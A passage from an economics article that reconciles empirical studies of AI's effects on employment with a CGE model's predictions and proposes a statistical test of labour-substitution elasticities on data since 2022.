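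Other studies find little overall change in employment. Lennox and Dixon cite work on Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found small net effects on employment and earnings in highly exposed occupations. They also cite a 2026 study of European Union firms by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, in which adopting AI raised productivity by 4 percent on average and had no significant short-run effect on employment.

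These findings can all be true at once. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up 8 percent of an occupation, a 13 percent fall in their employment reduces the total by only about 1 percent, and a little extra hiring of older workers would offset it. If the European firms' 4 percent gain is in output per worker and their employment did not change, their output also rose by 4 percent, so higher sales offset the labour they saved. The firms may have taken some of those sales from competitors that did not adopt AI, and those competitors may have cut jobs as a result.

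None of this contradicts Lennox and Dixon's model, partly because it predicts little about the short run. It does not distinguish workers by age, so it makes no prediction about young workers. The largest fall in employment it predicts for any occupation is 22 percent over roughly two decades, or about 1.2 percent a year if the decline is steady. In the decade to 2024, employment fell by more than 15 percent in seven of Australia's 97 occupations and rose by more than 50 percent in 21. A loss of 1.2 percent a year would be hard to see among changes of that size. The model also predicts fewer delivery drivers. That occupation has grown strongly, but a few more years of growth would not prove the model wrong.

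Older forms of AI have a longer record. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify which AI applications firms had developed and which tasks those applications resembled. To separate cause from effect, they used the fact that some firms had traditionally hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper for those firms to adopt.

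An occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years when the average exposure of its tasks was one standard deviation higher. The share rose by about 7.5 percent when the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend more time on the rest of the job. Two occupations with the same average exposure can therefore respond quite differently, and a single σ between AI and labour would not capture that difference.

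Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people, so the overall effects were much smaller. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years. Food preparation workers also lost share, although AI did little of their work, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly. Comparing only exposed and unexposed occupations would not have revealed this effect.

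### A test on data since 2022

A CGE modeller could test competing assumptions about σ on the years since ChatGPT appeared. The modeller would start with a model calibrated to 2022, with employment by industry and occupation. Because firms spent so little on generative AI that year, a plain CES function would suit at least some industries poorly, and the modeller would need a task model or a latent technology as well. A model that follows the economy from year to year would suit the test best, and Lennox and Dixon have already used a simpler version of their task structure in one.

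Next, the modeller should enter the prices that firms faced. Bontadini and colleagues report that leading models cost $45 per million tokens in March 2023 and $21 in March 2026, or about $8 after adjusting for capability. The modeller should run the model with both series, because the unadjusted one leaves out improvements in what AI can do, while the adjusted one treats all of them as price cuts.

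Following Dixon and Rimmer, the modeller could also enter the actual figures for GDP, trade and energy, so that errors in forecasting them do not obscure the effect of AI. But the modeller must project changes in labour-saving technology from data before 2022, because technology terms calculated from later data would absorb AI's effects and make any σ fit.

The modeller could then run the same model with σ at 0.5, 0.89 and 2, and once more with a growing list of tasks that AI can do. All the parameters should come from earlier evidence, so that the modeller cannot adjust them until one version fits best. For each version, the modeller would compare predicted and actual employment by occupation.

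A small average error is the wrong standard for judging these forecasts. Hampole and colleagues estimate that AI exposure explained about 14 percent of the variation in employment growth across occupations. If that share still holds, and other influences are unrelated to AI, a model that predicted AI's effects perfectly would have a typical error only about 7 percent smaller than the error from predicting average growth for every occupation (√0.86 is about 0.93).

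Regressing actual employment changes on the predicted effects of AI would be more informative. A slope of one would mean the predicted effects are about the right size. With 97 occupations and the same 14 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correct model would be roughly 0.5 to 1.5. A model that predicted effects twice the true size would have a slope of 0.5, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.75, so the test would reject it. A model that predicted effects half the true size would barely pass.

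Employment data alone would still not determine σ. A high σ with no new tasks and a low σ with many new tasks can imply similar job losses in the same occupations. Telling these two cases apart also requires data on what firms spent on AI and for which tasks.
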